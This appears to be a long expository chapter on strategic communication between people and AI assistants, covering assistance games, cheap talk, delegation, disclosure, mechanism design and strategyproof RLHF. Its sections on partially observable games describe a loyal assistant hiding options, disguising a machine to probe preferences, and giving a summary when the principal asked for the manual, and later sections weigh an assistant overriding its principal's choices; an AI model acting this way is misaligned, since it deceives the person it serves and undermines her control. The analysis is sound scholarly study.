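An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the difference. A principal and an assistant make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the principal and each staple 1 − θ, and the assistant initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The principal first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees which items the principal made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

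Suppose the assistant assumes she chooses whatever is worth most to her in itself. She would then make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. So if she makes two paperclips, the assistant concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. Its best response is to act on the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips.

Now let θ be 0.54, a slight preference for paperclips.

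| She makes | Worth to her | The assistant's estimate of θ | It makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.08 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 48.60 | 49.68 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would do better to make two paperclips. But the assistant mistakes two paperclips for a sign of a strong preference, so she would gain 0.08 on her own batch and lose 1.4 on the assistant's. She does better to make one of each, although on the literal reading she is then telling the assistant that she is indifferent, which is untrue.

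Her inaccurate signal gives the assistant a more accurate belief than the "accurate" demonstration would. It leads to an estimate of 0.50, which is only 0.04 from the truth, while the demonstration would have left the estimate 0.21 away. The signal also becomes accurate once the assistant understands her strategy. Making two paperclips earns her 92θ in total and making one of each earns 51, so one of each is better for every θ between 0.5 and 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the same is true down to 41/92, or about 0.446. An assistant that knows this will take one of each to mean that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which is true. It will still make 50 of each, so neither player has any reason to change.

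The principal acts differently from how she would if nobody were watching because she has only three possible signals, and each of them also produces goods. If she could tell the assistant "0.54", she would make two paperclips, the assistant would make 50 of each, and the total would be 51.08. Averaged over all values of θ, changing her demonstrations in this way raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27. But the example proves that behaving as one would unobserved is not always the best way to teach a loyal observer, even one that expects exactly that behaviour.

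Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger effect in a simulation in which a principal steered a robot around a grid to teach it which squares were valuable. The "expert" demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas, which collected less reward along the way but taught the robot much more about the grid. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations on every measure they used. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed its teacher was roughly, but not perfectly, efficient. A robot that assumes perfection cannot tell apart the many preferences that lead to the same perfect route, while one that assumes random movement learns nothing. A program played the principal, so the results show what would benefit a teacher, not what people do. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues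 think designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way. People already do something similar when they ask a barber for "very short" because they know he tends to leave it long.

So a better test of honesty in an assistance game is whether the principal is trying to give the assistant the belief that will help it most, since an honest signal need not be literally true. The woman making one of each and the barber's customer pass this test. Tom fails it because he wants the assistant to keep thinking that he minds only the drive.

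### What later work relaxes and keeps

Researchers have since made the game larger and less idealized. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies mostly used about ten possible preferences or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. Most of the other changes concern premise 5. In these versions, the assistant misreads the principal, has to learn how to read them, or sees only part of the world. The game still has a shared reward and a single principal.

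*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly a robot can do when it interprets a person's actions literally. The person and the robot take turns adding blocks to a small stack, and the person wants one of two shapes. The first needs the next block beside the stack. The second needs one block beside it and one on top, in either order. If the person places a block beside the stack, a literal robot that initially gave the first shape a probability b can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. Starting from 25%, it reaches at most 40%, so it builds the second shape. It also builds the second shape if she places the block on top. If she wants the first shape, she therefore can't get it by acting either honestly or dishonestly.

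A *pragmatic* robot, which assumes that she chooses her actions to inform it, avoids this problem. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that obvious by placing the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step. Other researchers have objected that pragmatic robots depend too heavily on whether the person is trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic reasoning gives people more control over the robot, whether or not its assumption is accurate. That seems right for someone who wants the robot to understand, but it would also make the robot easier for someone like Tom to mislead.

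Players who have not settled on a way of communicating may be able to learn one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats for T rounds, with preferences that can change between rounds. The assistant sees what the principal does and then how large the reward was, an advantage the maker of paperclips lacked. They give both players efficient procedures that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, less a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code, in which strings of the principal's actions stand for assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as about the square root of T. No efficient method can guarantee a share above 63% unless two classes of computing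 problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

These guarantees apply only if the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the players behave. An adversary who chose each new preference after watching the earlier rounds could keep the average shortfall from approaching zero. The principal also has to follow her half of the procedure by computing in every round what a single planner in charge of both players would do, which no real job seeker will do. So the result shows that players who share a reward still face a hard coordination problem even when nobody wants to mislead anyone, and that the problem is partly solvable in principle.

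*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world. The best pair of policies is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from it alone, so the principal still has no reason to deceive an assistant that plays its part. But a loyal assistant may now have reasons to hide things from her. In one example, she is choosing a software version from a list, and only the assistant can see which versions will work on her machine. If it cannot speak to her, its best move is to delete the versions that won't work. Each deletion removes information, but she can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which is what she needs to know.

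In another example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant needs to know which of two types of computer the principal prefers, but both machines on offer are the same type, so her choice between them won't reveal it. She could use the choice as a code, with each machine standing for one type, but hardly anyone would think of doing this. The assistant can learn her preference by disguising one machine as the other type and seeing which she picks. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the principal never has to make a worse choice just to send a signal. They add that real messages take time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes fail to understand each other.

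Even when an assistant can communicate freely, it may have reason to withhold information, because people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much, and a short summary only which is better. In their model, people make more errors when they think less is at stake. With the manual, she sometimes learns that the difference is only 1 and chooses carelessly, so she gets about 3.86 on average. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4 and gets about 3.93 on average. An assistant that only maximized her reward would therefore give her the summary, even if she had asked for the manual.

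## Withholding and shading when the assistant has its own view of the principal's good

Designers sometimes deliberately drop the first of the six premises, that the assistant pursues only the principal's utility. A doctor may think that patients tend to ask for slightly more painkiller than is good for them, and a savings app may hold back money that its user would like to spend. An assistant that aims at informed desire or need, instead of what the principal wants now, is in the same position whenever she disagrees with it. The assistant may well be right, but she now gains if it believes something slightly false about her, so she has a reason to shade what she tells it.

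Suppose Tom has admitted that his manager is the problem, and the assistant is negotiating a move for him. It can accept a pay cut of up to £10,000 a year to get him out. The sensible size of the cut depends on how bad things are at work, which only Tom knows. The assistant gives more weight to his pension than he does, so it always favours a cut £500 smaller than the one he wants. Both of them know this. What should Tom say when the assistant asks how bad things are, and how much of his answer should it believe?

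### Why the assistant cannot believe an exact answer

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of this problem. (Joel Sobel, the economist, is not the Sobel who wrote about ideal advisers.) The model is a signalling game, with Tom here as the sender and the assistant as the receiver. Let θ be the cut the assistant would choose if it knew everything Tom knows, on a scale where 0 is no cut and 1 is £10,000. Tom wants θ + b, where b is 0.05. If the assistant agrees to a cut of a, the payoffs are

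assistant: −(a − θ)²

Tom: −(a − θ − b)²

so each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual cut and the one they would have picked. The assistant starts out thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and Tom's message is cheap talk.

Suppose θ is 0.40 and the assistant believes whatever figure it hears. Tom will say 0.45 and get exactly what he wants. If the assistant learns to subtract 0.05, he will say 0.50, and if it learns to subtract 0.10, he will say 0.55. This never settles, because under any code that let the assistant work out θ exactly, Tom would do better to send the message meant for someone at θ + b.

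The argument assumes that the possible situations lie close together. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through a case where θ can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. With b at 3/16, someone at 0 gains by claiming ¼, because this leaves her 1/16 from her ideal instead of 3/16. If b were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave her further from her ideal than the truth would, so she would tell the truth. Tom might therefore honestly report how many days a week he works with his manager but still shade his answer about how bad those days are, where he can exaggerate slightly.

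### Why vaguer answers can work

The assistant can still learn something from answers that only place θ within a range, provided nobody gains by claiming the next range up. Suppose one message means that θ is between t₀ and t₁, and the next that it is between t₁ and t₂. The assistant responds to each by choosing the middle of the range. Someone exactly at the cut-off t₁ has to be indifferent between the two responses, or people just to one side of it would switch messages. This person's ideal, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

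t₁ + b = ½ × [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

which rearranges to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, and for Tom 4b is 0.2. Four ranges won't fit on a scale of length 1, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. With three ranges the extra widths add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to share equally. The widths are then about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the cut-offs are at about 0.133 and 0.467.

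| What Tom conveys | Cut the assistant would think right | Cut it agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| Things are tolerable | £0 to £1,333 | £667 |
| Things are bad | £1,333 to £4,667 | £3,000 |
| Things are very bad | £4,667 to £10,000 | £7,333 |

Tom can give an exact figure, such as "£6,200", but the assistant will learn only that he is in the top range. The lowest range is the narrowest because people shade upwards, so the assistant learns more from someone who says things are tolerable than from someone who says they are very bad.

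Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, every equilibrium of such a game divides the scale into ranges like this. (Their proof that these equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.) Some equilibria are less informative. In one, Tom talks at random and the assistant ignores him, and neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. Before Tom knows how bad things will get, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with three ranges.

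Wolitzky reports a later argument for expecting the most informative version. With only two ranges, the cut-off would be £4,000 and the assistant would agree to £2,000 for everyone below it. Someone whose situation called for no cut would want £500, and would be better off if she could say "none" and get £0. The assistant has little reason to doubt her, since people in this game normally exaggerate upwards. With three ranges she gets £667, which is closer to £500 than £0 is, so she no longer wants to say "none".

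### What the assistant loses by deciding for itself

Within a range of width w the average squared error is w²/12, and θ falls in that range with probability w. So the assistant's expected loss is

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 ≈ 0.016

Taking the square root and converting back to money gives a typical error of about £1,262. If the assistant had let Tom choose, he would have taken θ + b every time, and its loss would have been b², or 0.0025, which is a typical error of £500. So even by its own standard, the assistant does much better by letting Tom make what it considers a mistake than by questioning him and then deciding.

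In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), this becomes a general result. The less informed party who holds the authority, here the assistant, does better to hand the decision to the better-informed one than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty. For Tom's case we can check this directly. With N ranges, the assistant's loss from asking and then deciding is

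1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so the total exceeds the loss from letting Tom choose. Asking can result in a smaller loss only when N is 1, in which case the assistant learns nothing.

| Disagreement | Usable messages | Typical error if it asks, then decides | Typical error if Tom decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 7 | £575 | £100 |
| £500 | 3 | £1,262 | £500 |
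| £1,200 | 2 | £1,877 | £1,200 |
| £2,700 | 1 | £2,887 | £2,700 |
| £3,500 | 1 | £2,887 | £3,500 |

Once the disagreement reaches £2,500, the assistant can learn nothing from what Tom says. By its own standard, it still does better to let him choose until the disagreement reaches about £2,887. Beyond that, it does better to ignore him and agree to £5,000 whatever his situation.

The assistant can often do better than either extreme by letting Tom choose freely up to a cap. When they disagree by £500, the best cap is £9,500, and the typical error falls slightly, to £483. When they disagree by £3,500, a cap of £6,500 reduces the error to about £2,556, which is lower than both figures in the last row of the table. Economists have proved that no other rule that relies only on Tom's reports would serve the assistant better in this case. The best cap leaves Tom some real choice until the disagreement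 reaches £5,000.

A veto is usually a worse safeguard. Dessein finds that keeping one typically lowers the holder's expected utility unless the conflict is extreme. Presumably this is because Tom would start picking cuts he thought would get past the veto, so his choices would reflect his real situation less closely.

Delegation also loses some of its advantage when the informed party has to do research first. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to find out. If Tom will make the decision himself, he may look into how soon he could leave and never open the pension statement. If he has to persuade the assistant, it will discount advice that reflects only his own concerns, so he has a reason to look into what matters to both of them. In the cases they characterise, communication then does better than delegation. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models communication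 through a go-between with the opposite bias, who filters the messages, and for some levels of disagreement this also does better than delegation.

An assistant might also keep one decision and hand over another. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that sharing control this way can improve the informed party's communication about the decision the other side keeps, but only if the two decisions are complementary, so that more of one makes the other worth more. Interview practice and the number of applications might be complementary in this sense. If the decisions are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

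All of these models assume that the informed party really is informed. Ruth knows more than the assistant about her daily life but less than she thinks about why she wants to move, and an assistant that let her choose would get her mistake along with her knowledge. (Whether an assistant may overrule someone, even where that would help, is an ethical question that these losses don't settle.)

Tom's bias also doesn't affect every kind of answer. In Wolitzky's example, a seller wants a buyer to buy either of two goods. The buyer has no reason to believe him if he says both are excellent. But the seller doesn't care which one the buyer picks, so he can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, Tom may overstate how much pay he would give up and how junior a post he would take, but still say honestly which of the two he would rather concede.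 Wolitzky warns that such equilibria may be fragile, because even a slight preference between the outcomes could determine what the speaker says. If Tom thought the assistant would be too reluctant to give ground on pay, his ranking would become suspect too.

### What the assistant can infer from silence

Sometimes a principal can prove what she says, as Nadia could by showing the assistant a letter from the hospital. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of theory about such cases to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom. In this theory, people can withhold information but cannot lie.

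Suppose the firm surveys its teams and rates how hard each manager is to work for, from 1 to 5, with every rating equally common. Tom can show the assistant his manager's rating or keep quiet about it, but he can't forge it. The assistant will agree to a larger cut if the rating is higher. Tom is now so desperate to leave that he wants the largest cut he can get.

Anyone with a 5 will show it, so the assistant can rule out a 5 when it hears nothing, and its best guess falls from 3 to 2.5. People with a 3 or a 4 now do better to show theirs, which lowers the guess to 1.5, so people with a 2 show theirs too. Only people with a 1 still keep quiet, so the assistant can infer a 1 from silence. Economists call this *unravelling*. It reveals everyone's number even though Tom and the assistant disagree too much for cheap talk to work at all.

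Unravelling stops early if some people have nothing to show, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose half of the firm's staff work in teams too small for the survey, and their managers are no better or worse than the rest. Of every 100 people, 50 have no rating and 10 have each of the five ratings. People with a 1 or a 2 can now keep quiet and pass as unrated. This makes 70 silent people, and the average for their managers is

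(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.57

The pattern is stable because someone with a 2 is happy to be taken for a 2.57, while someone with a 3 is not. The unrated people lose by it, even though they are hiding nothing. Their managers average 3, but the assistant treats them as 2.57 because it groups them with people who are hiding their ratings.

Silence is also harder to interpret when disclosure has a drawback. Suppose again that every team has a rating, but showing it identifies the team, and Tom would accept being thought 1.2 points lower to avoid that. People with a 5 or a 4 still disclose their ratings, which lowers the guess for anyone who stays silent to 2. For someone with a 3, disclosing would be worth only 3 minus 1.2, or 1.8, so he stays silent, as does everyone with a lower rating.

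Nadia's case shows how badly the unravelling argument can mislead an assistant that forgets how hard disclosure can be. She has a serious reason for her request and a letter that would prove it, but she can't bear anyone to know. An assistant that treated silence as an admission would conclude that nothing much was wrong at home, and it would make its worst mistakes about the people who most value their privacy.

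Listeners can also be too trusting. An assistant that kept guessing 3 whenever it heard nothing would overrate people with a 1 or a 2 by an average of 1.5 points, giving them a reason to stay quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete. They withheld more when they expected to gain more from it, and their expectations about receivers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An assistant that later finds out what people left unsaid could perhaps learn how suspicious to be, but one that handles each request once and never learns the outcome may not.

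### Why promises about an answer matter

When the assistant did well by letting Tom choose, it was keeping a promise it had a reason to break. Suppose it promises to accept any figure up to £9,500, and Tom names £4,500. It can now work out that the right cut, in its view, is £4,000, and it would prefer to agree only to that. If Tom expects this, he will name £5,000 instead, and they will soon be back to three usable messages. Each £500 correction looks like an improvement when the assistant makes it, but Tom's expectation of such corrections raises the assistant's typical error from £483 to £1,262.

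Economists call this a *commitment problem*. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from delegation by whether the receiver can commit to a rule for responding to messages. A receiver that can commit has more outcomes to choose from, because it can promise a response it would not want to give after hearing the message. So an assistant that decides how to use people's answers only after hearing them should expect fewer frank answers.

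The simplest remedy is to make the promise hard to break, for example by letting Tom sign any agreement below the cap himself. Reputation can also help. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek study a long-lived decision-maker who deals with a series of informed people, who each appear only once. They find that when the disagreement is small, the best arrangement for almost any distribution of situations is threshold delegation, which works much like Tom's cap. An AI assistant with thousands of users is in some ways like this decision-maker, since breaking a promise to one user could make the others less candid. But this gives the assistant a reason to keep its word only if the others find out, and most users never learn what an assistant did with somebody else's answers.

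Tom would gain from a binding promise of his own to tell the truth. With three messages, his expected loss is about 0.018, which is the assistant's 0.016 plus b². With the promise, it would be only b², or 0.0025, because the assistant would always agree to a cut £500 below his ideal. Exaggerating doesn't help him on average, because the assistant allows for it, but once he knows how bad things are he can't credibly stop. He would have to commit himself before he knew what the year would bring, perhaps by letting the assistant read his work messages. Theorists study this kind of commitment by the sender as *Bayesian persuasion*.

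### How people and language models shade in practice

Nobody in Tom's position works out cut-offs at £1,333 and £4,667. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of cheap-talk experiments, that even when people have a rich language, it isn't obvious how they would use it to reach such an equilibrium. Experiments can more easily test the prediction that closer interests lead to better information, which doesn't require anyone to hit the exact cut-offs.

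Chung and Harbaugh tested a model in which an expert advises a decision-maker, and found that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying. They conclude that making an adviser's incentives transparent can improve communication but does not necessarily make the advice unbiased. This suggests that an assistant that knows about Tom's bias might learn somewhat more from him than the three-message calculation allows, but should still discount some of what he says.

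In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in Tom's role. They told each model the true θ, the size of the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. They collected 39,569 responses, using biases from 0 to 0.12. In the basic version of the task, the models mostly reported θ plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, for instance, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b.

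This is the padding that Tom tried first, and a receiver who knows about it can undo it by subtracting b. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At the largest bias, the models averaged about 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes one model that too often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

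Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many ranges it had. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. But the formula for the ranges is standard and was very likely in the training data, so the models may have reproduced it instead of deriving it.

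The results also don't show that the models would stay candid if vagueness served them better. The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated θ from the messages after the models had sent them, and it could learn to undo any constant exaggeration. A sender who reveals everything to such a receiver loses b², while one who uses the equilibrium ranges loses b² plus the loss from the errors those ranges cause. So the models lost less by exaggerating transparently than they would have by using the equilibrium ranges.

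We can infer even less about human principals from the benchmark. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in earlier laboratory games also revealed more than the theory predicts, and revealed less as interests diverged. But Tom isn't given a value of θ to six decimal places, and he may not know b either. He also has his job and reputation to think about, and can hope to fool a listener who hasn't seen hundreds of his earlier messages. A developer who tested an assistant on users simulated by these models might find that subtracting a constant was enough to recover what those users wanted. The same correction could fail badly with Tom, because he might exaggerate by £2,000 one day and not at all the next.

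## Misreporting to an assistant that serves several people

People can have a reason to mislead an assistant that serves several of them, even if it has no opinion about what is good for them. Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a shared house. Anna wants 18 degrees, Ben wants 20 and Carla wants 24, and each is happier the closer the house is to their figure. The assistant asks all three what they want and sets the heating to the average. If everyone is honest, that is about 20.7 degrees. If Carla says 34 instead, the average is 24, which is what she wants.

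Carla misreports even though the assistant isn't working against her, because it gives her a third of the weight and she would like all of it. The others can misreport too. Anna could answer Carla's 34 by saying 0, which would bring the house back to 18, and Ben could answer both of them by saying 26.

Now suppose the assistant sets the median, the middle of the three figures. The result is 20 if everyone reports honestly, and it is still 20 if Carla says 34, because Ben's figure stays in the middle. She can change the result only by claiming to want less than 20, which would make the house colder. Anna can change it only by claiming to want more than 20, which would make the house warmer, and Ben already has what he wants. Each of them does best by telling the truth, whatever the others say. Economists call such a rule *strategyproof*. This is a stronger kind of incentive compatibility than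 in Myerson's sale, where honesty was the seller's best policy only if the buyer was honest too.

Using the median to get honest reports adds little discomfort here. If we measure discomfort by the square of the distance from each person's ideal, the total is 20 under the median and 18.7 under an average of honest reports, but 52 if Carla misreports to raise the average to 24.

Using the median would do more harm if Carla had a circulation disorder that made anything below 22 degrees painful, because the median doesn't reflect how much each person minds. If the assistant gave extra weight to people who said they suffered in the cold, Anna could say that she suffered in the heat, and the exaggeration would start again. So using the median gets honest answers partly by ignoring how strongly people feel, which is what an assistant would most like to know.

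### The revelation principle

A more sophisticated procedure, with several rounds of offers or a budget of points to spend, might do better. The *revelation principle* makes the search for one much simpler. The designer can reach any equilibrium outcome of any procedure by asking people for their types, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium.

The heating example shows why. Suppose the assistant goes back to averaging but accepts only figures from 10 to 30, and the housemates know one another's tastes. Anna will say 10 and Carla 30, and Ben can then say 20 and get it. The assistant could instead ask for their real preferences and do the exaggerating for them. It would turn 18, 20 and 24 into 10, 20 and 30, and set the heating to 20. Carla has no reason to lie to this assistant, because it already exaggerates for her as well as she could herself. In general, if someone could gain by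 reporting a false type under the new procedure, they could have gained under the old one by behaving like a person of that type, and then the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

The argument requires people to know their own types. If they don't, as with Ruth, their honest reports will be mistaken. The argument also requires a designer who can commit to the rules. Once the housemates have honestly said 18, 20 and 24, an assistant that wants to minimize squared discomfort would do better to choose the average, 20.7, than the median it promised, 20. If the housemates expect it to do that, they will report as they would to an averaging assistant, and Carla will say 34. Tom's assistant had the same commitment problem with his pay cut, although the housemates' assistant has no bias of its own.

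The principle also assumes that people lose nothing by revealing their type. A procedure that asks everyone for everything is the worst kind for Nadia, who would accept a poorer outcome to keep her father's illness private. She might do better with a procedure that lets her ask for "short notice" without saying why, and the principle does not guarantee that a fully revealing procedure can match it.

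Even when the assumptions hold, honesty may be only one equilibrium among several. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two people who each have one of two types. Neither loses anything if both tell the truth or both lie, but each loses 1 if only one is honest. Both lying is therefore also an equilibrium, and it may be a bad one for the designer. Giving each person a third possible message can eliminate that equilibrium. In the example, the third message is always better for them than lying, and once nobody lies, honesty is better than the third message. A procedure that lets people report only their types can't do this.

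Whitmeyer proves that a designer can safely replace every procedure with a truthful one in every environment only if she assumes that people will play the equilibrium she prefers. If she can make unrestricted payments and people's types are independent, she can get as close as she likes to the same result with a procedure whose only equilibrium is honest. An assistant that divides up heating or attention usually can't pay anyone, so it has to rely on people settling on the honest equilibrium.

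### Why no rule suits every kind of preference

The revelation principle doesn't guarantee that honesty is best whatever other people do. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that almost no rule can guarantee this. If a rule doesn't involve chance and people can have any preferences, it can always give every person a best action, regardless of what the others do, only if one person decides the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes.

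The median is strategyproof here because each housemate has one ideal temperature and likes the house less the further it moves from that temperature in either direction. Suppose Carla still likes 24 best, but has an electric heater that the others let her use only when the house is at 18 or below, so she now prefers 18 to 20. If she honestly says 24, she gets 20, and if she says 18, she gets 18. The median is no longer strategyproof, and the assistant can't tell from the number 18 that she has misreported.

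Choosing at random helps only a little. The assistant could draw a name each week and set the temperature that person asks for, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But the average squared discomfort would be about 37, nearly twice what it is under the median. In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance and found that the strategyproof ones are all lotteries over two simple kinds of rule: those in which a single person chooses from a menu, and those in which only two outcomes are possible.

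Charging money helps more. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose Anna would pay £2 a week and Ben £1 to have the heating at 20 degrees rather than 24, while Carla would pay £5 for 24. The assistant sets 24 and charges Carla £3. She would pay the same £3 if she had said £50, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If 24 were worth only £2 to her, exaggerating could make her pay £3 for it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the idea to people who only compare options and never name an amount. Payments reveal how much people mind, which the median could not, but they measure it in money. If Carla is ill and poor, she may offer less than a healthy, richer housemate who needs the warmth less.

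### Demonstrations that cost something

People can exaggerate through their actions as well as their words. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to one robot with N principals who want different things. In the version they study most closely, each person has a private reward function and gives one demonstration. The robot watches all the demonstrations, then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. Gibbard's result for rules that involve chance applies here, with demonstrations in place of votes.

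One might hope that a useful lie would at least be hard to work out. Fickinger and colleagues show that it isn't, for a common family of learning methods. These methods describe behaviour by a list of features, such as how often someone visits each kind of square on a grid, and choose a policy whose features match the average of the demonstrations. A strategic person should then demonstrate features as close as possible to

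N × (features of their own ideal policy) − (sum of the features everyone else demonstrated)

With three people and one feature, temperature, this is 3 × 24 − (18 + 20) = 34, which is Carla's lie. For longer lists of features and many steps, finding the best false demonstration is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the task. The liar needs to know or guess what the others will show.

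Whether lying helps a person also depends on what the others want. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) paired a simulated person with two different partners on a small grid. An honest demonstration was best when the partner had similar tastes, but a misleading one was better when the partner cared about something else entirely.

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from behaviour that matters to the person doing it. They call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Person i now chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

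β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + the expected value of Rᵢ(what the robot then does)

where β is the weight of the demonstration's own consequences relative to the robot's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, then β > M is enough to make honesty best under any rule. A false demonstration costs at least β × 1, and nothing the robot does can be worth more than M. If rewards can take other values, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the best reward and the next best. (In tasks with many steps, M and γ have to describe the reward for the whole sequence for this reasoning to work, although the paper defines them for a single step.)

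For the housemates, this might mean that each of them runs the heating for a trial period. If Carla sets 34 degrees to influence the assistant, she has to sit in that heat. Suppose the assistant then averages the temperatures it saw, the other two were honest, and Carla's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from her ideal temperature. If the trial lasts as long as the assistant's later control of the heating, so that β is 1, she does best to set 25 degrees, and the house ends up at 21. She still exaggerates slightly because the first fraction of a degree barely bothers her, which means that γ in the condition is zero. But if a one-week trial decides the next twenty weeks, β is 1/20. She should then set about 31 degrees, and the house ends up at 23.

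This limit is serious because people mostly want assistants that learn quickly and then act for a long time. In a grid simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

Smaller values of β can still remove a good deal of lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters choosing among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. If one voter values them at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the other two have split between her second and third choices, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. A vote for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.40, so she should abandon her favourite. When β is 1, she also gets the value of the option she votes for, whether or not it wins. An honest vote is then worth 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a tactical one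 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. A voter with values of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 would still vote tactically. Across all possible sets of values, the share for which the best vote depends on how the others vote falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters had it making racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by feeding it extreme examples. Fickinger and colleagues think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such things has consequences. They are probably right, but work accounts would have introduced a different distortion. Tom's employer can read his work email, so what he writes there about his manager is a poor guide to what he thinks. Consequences make a demonstration honest only if they depend on the preference the assistant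 is meant to learn, and they can make it less honest if they depend on who is watching.

Honest demonstrations can also leave out what a group most needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot work with people in turn and reward each person only for actions they have not chosen before, so that they have to move on to their second choices.

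### Training a model on strategic feedback

Developers commonly adjust language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People known as labelers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A labeler who wants the model to share her politics or her taste in prose has the same motive as Carla. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when labelers differ in ways the system can't detect, standard RLHF in effect combines their answers by a points system called the Borda count, which can reward people for misreporting. Labelers who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunity to misreport, because they can also try to build up influence over later rounds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) addresses this problem.

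*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k labelers who each compare n fixed pairs of options. A labeler's reward for an option is a weighted sum of the option's d known features, and her answers are noisy but tend towards the option with the higher reward. A strategic labeler picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would. The system aims for the highest average reward across the labelers, based on their true weights.

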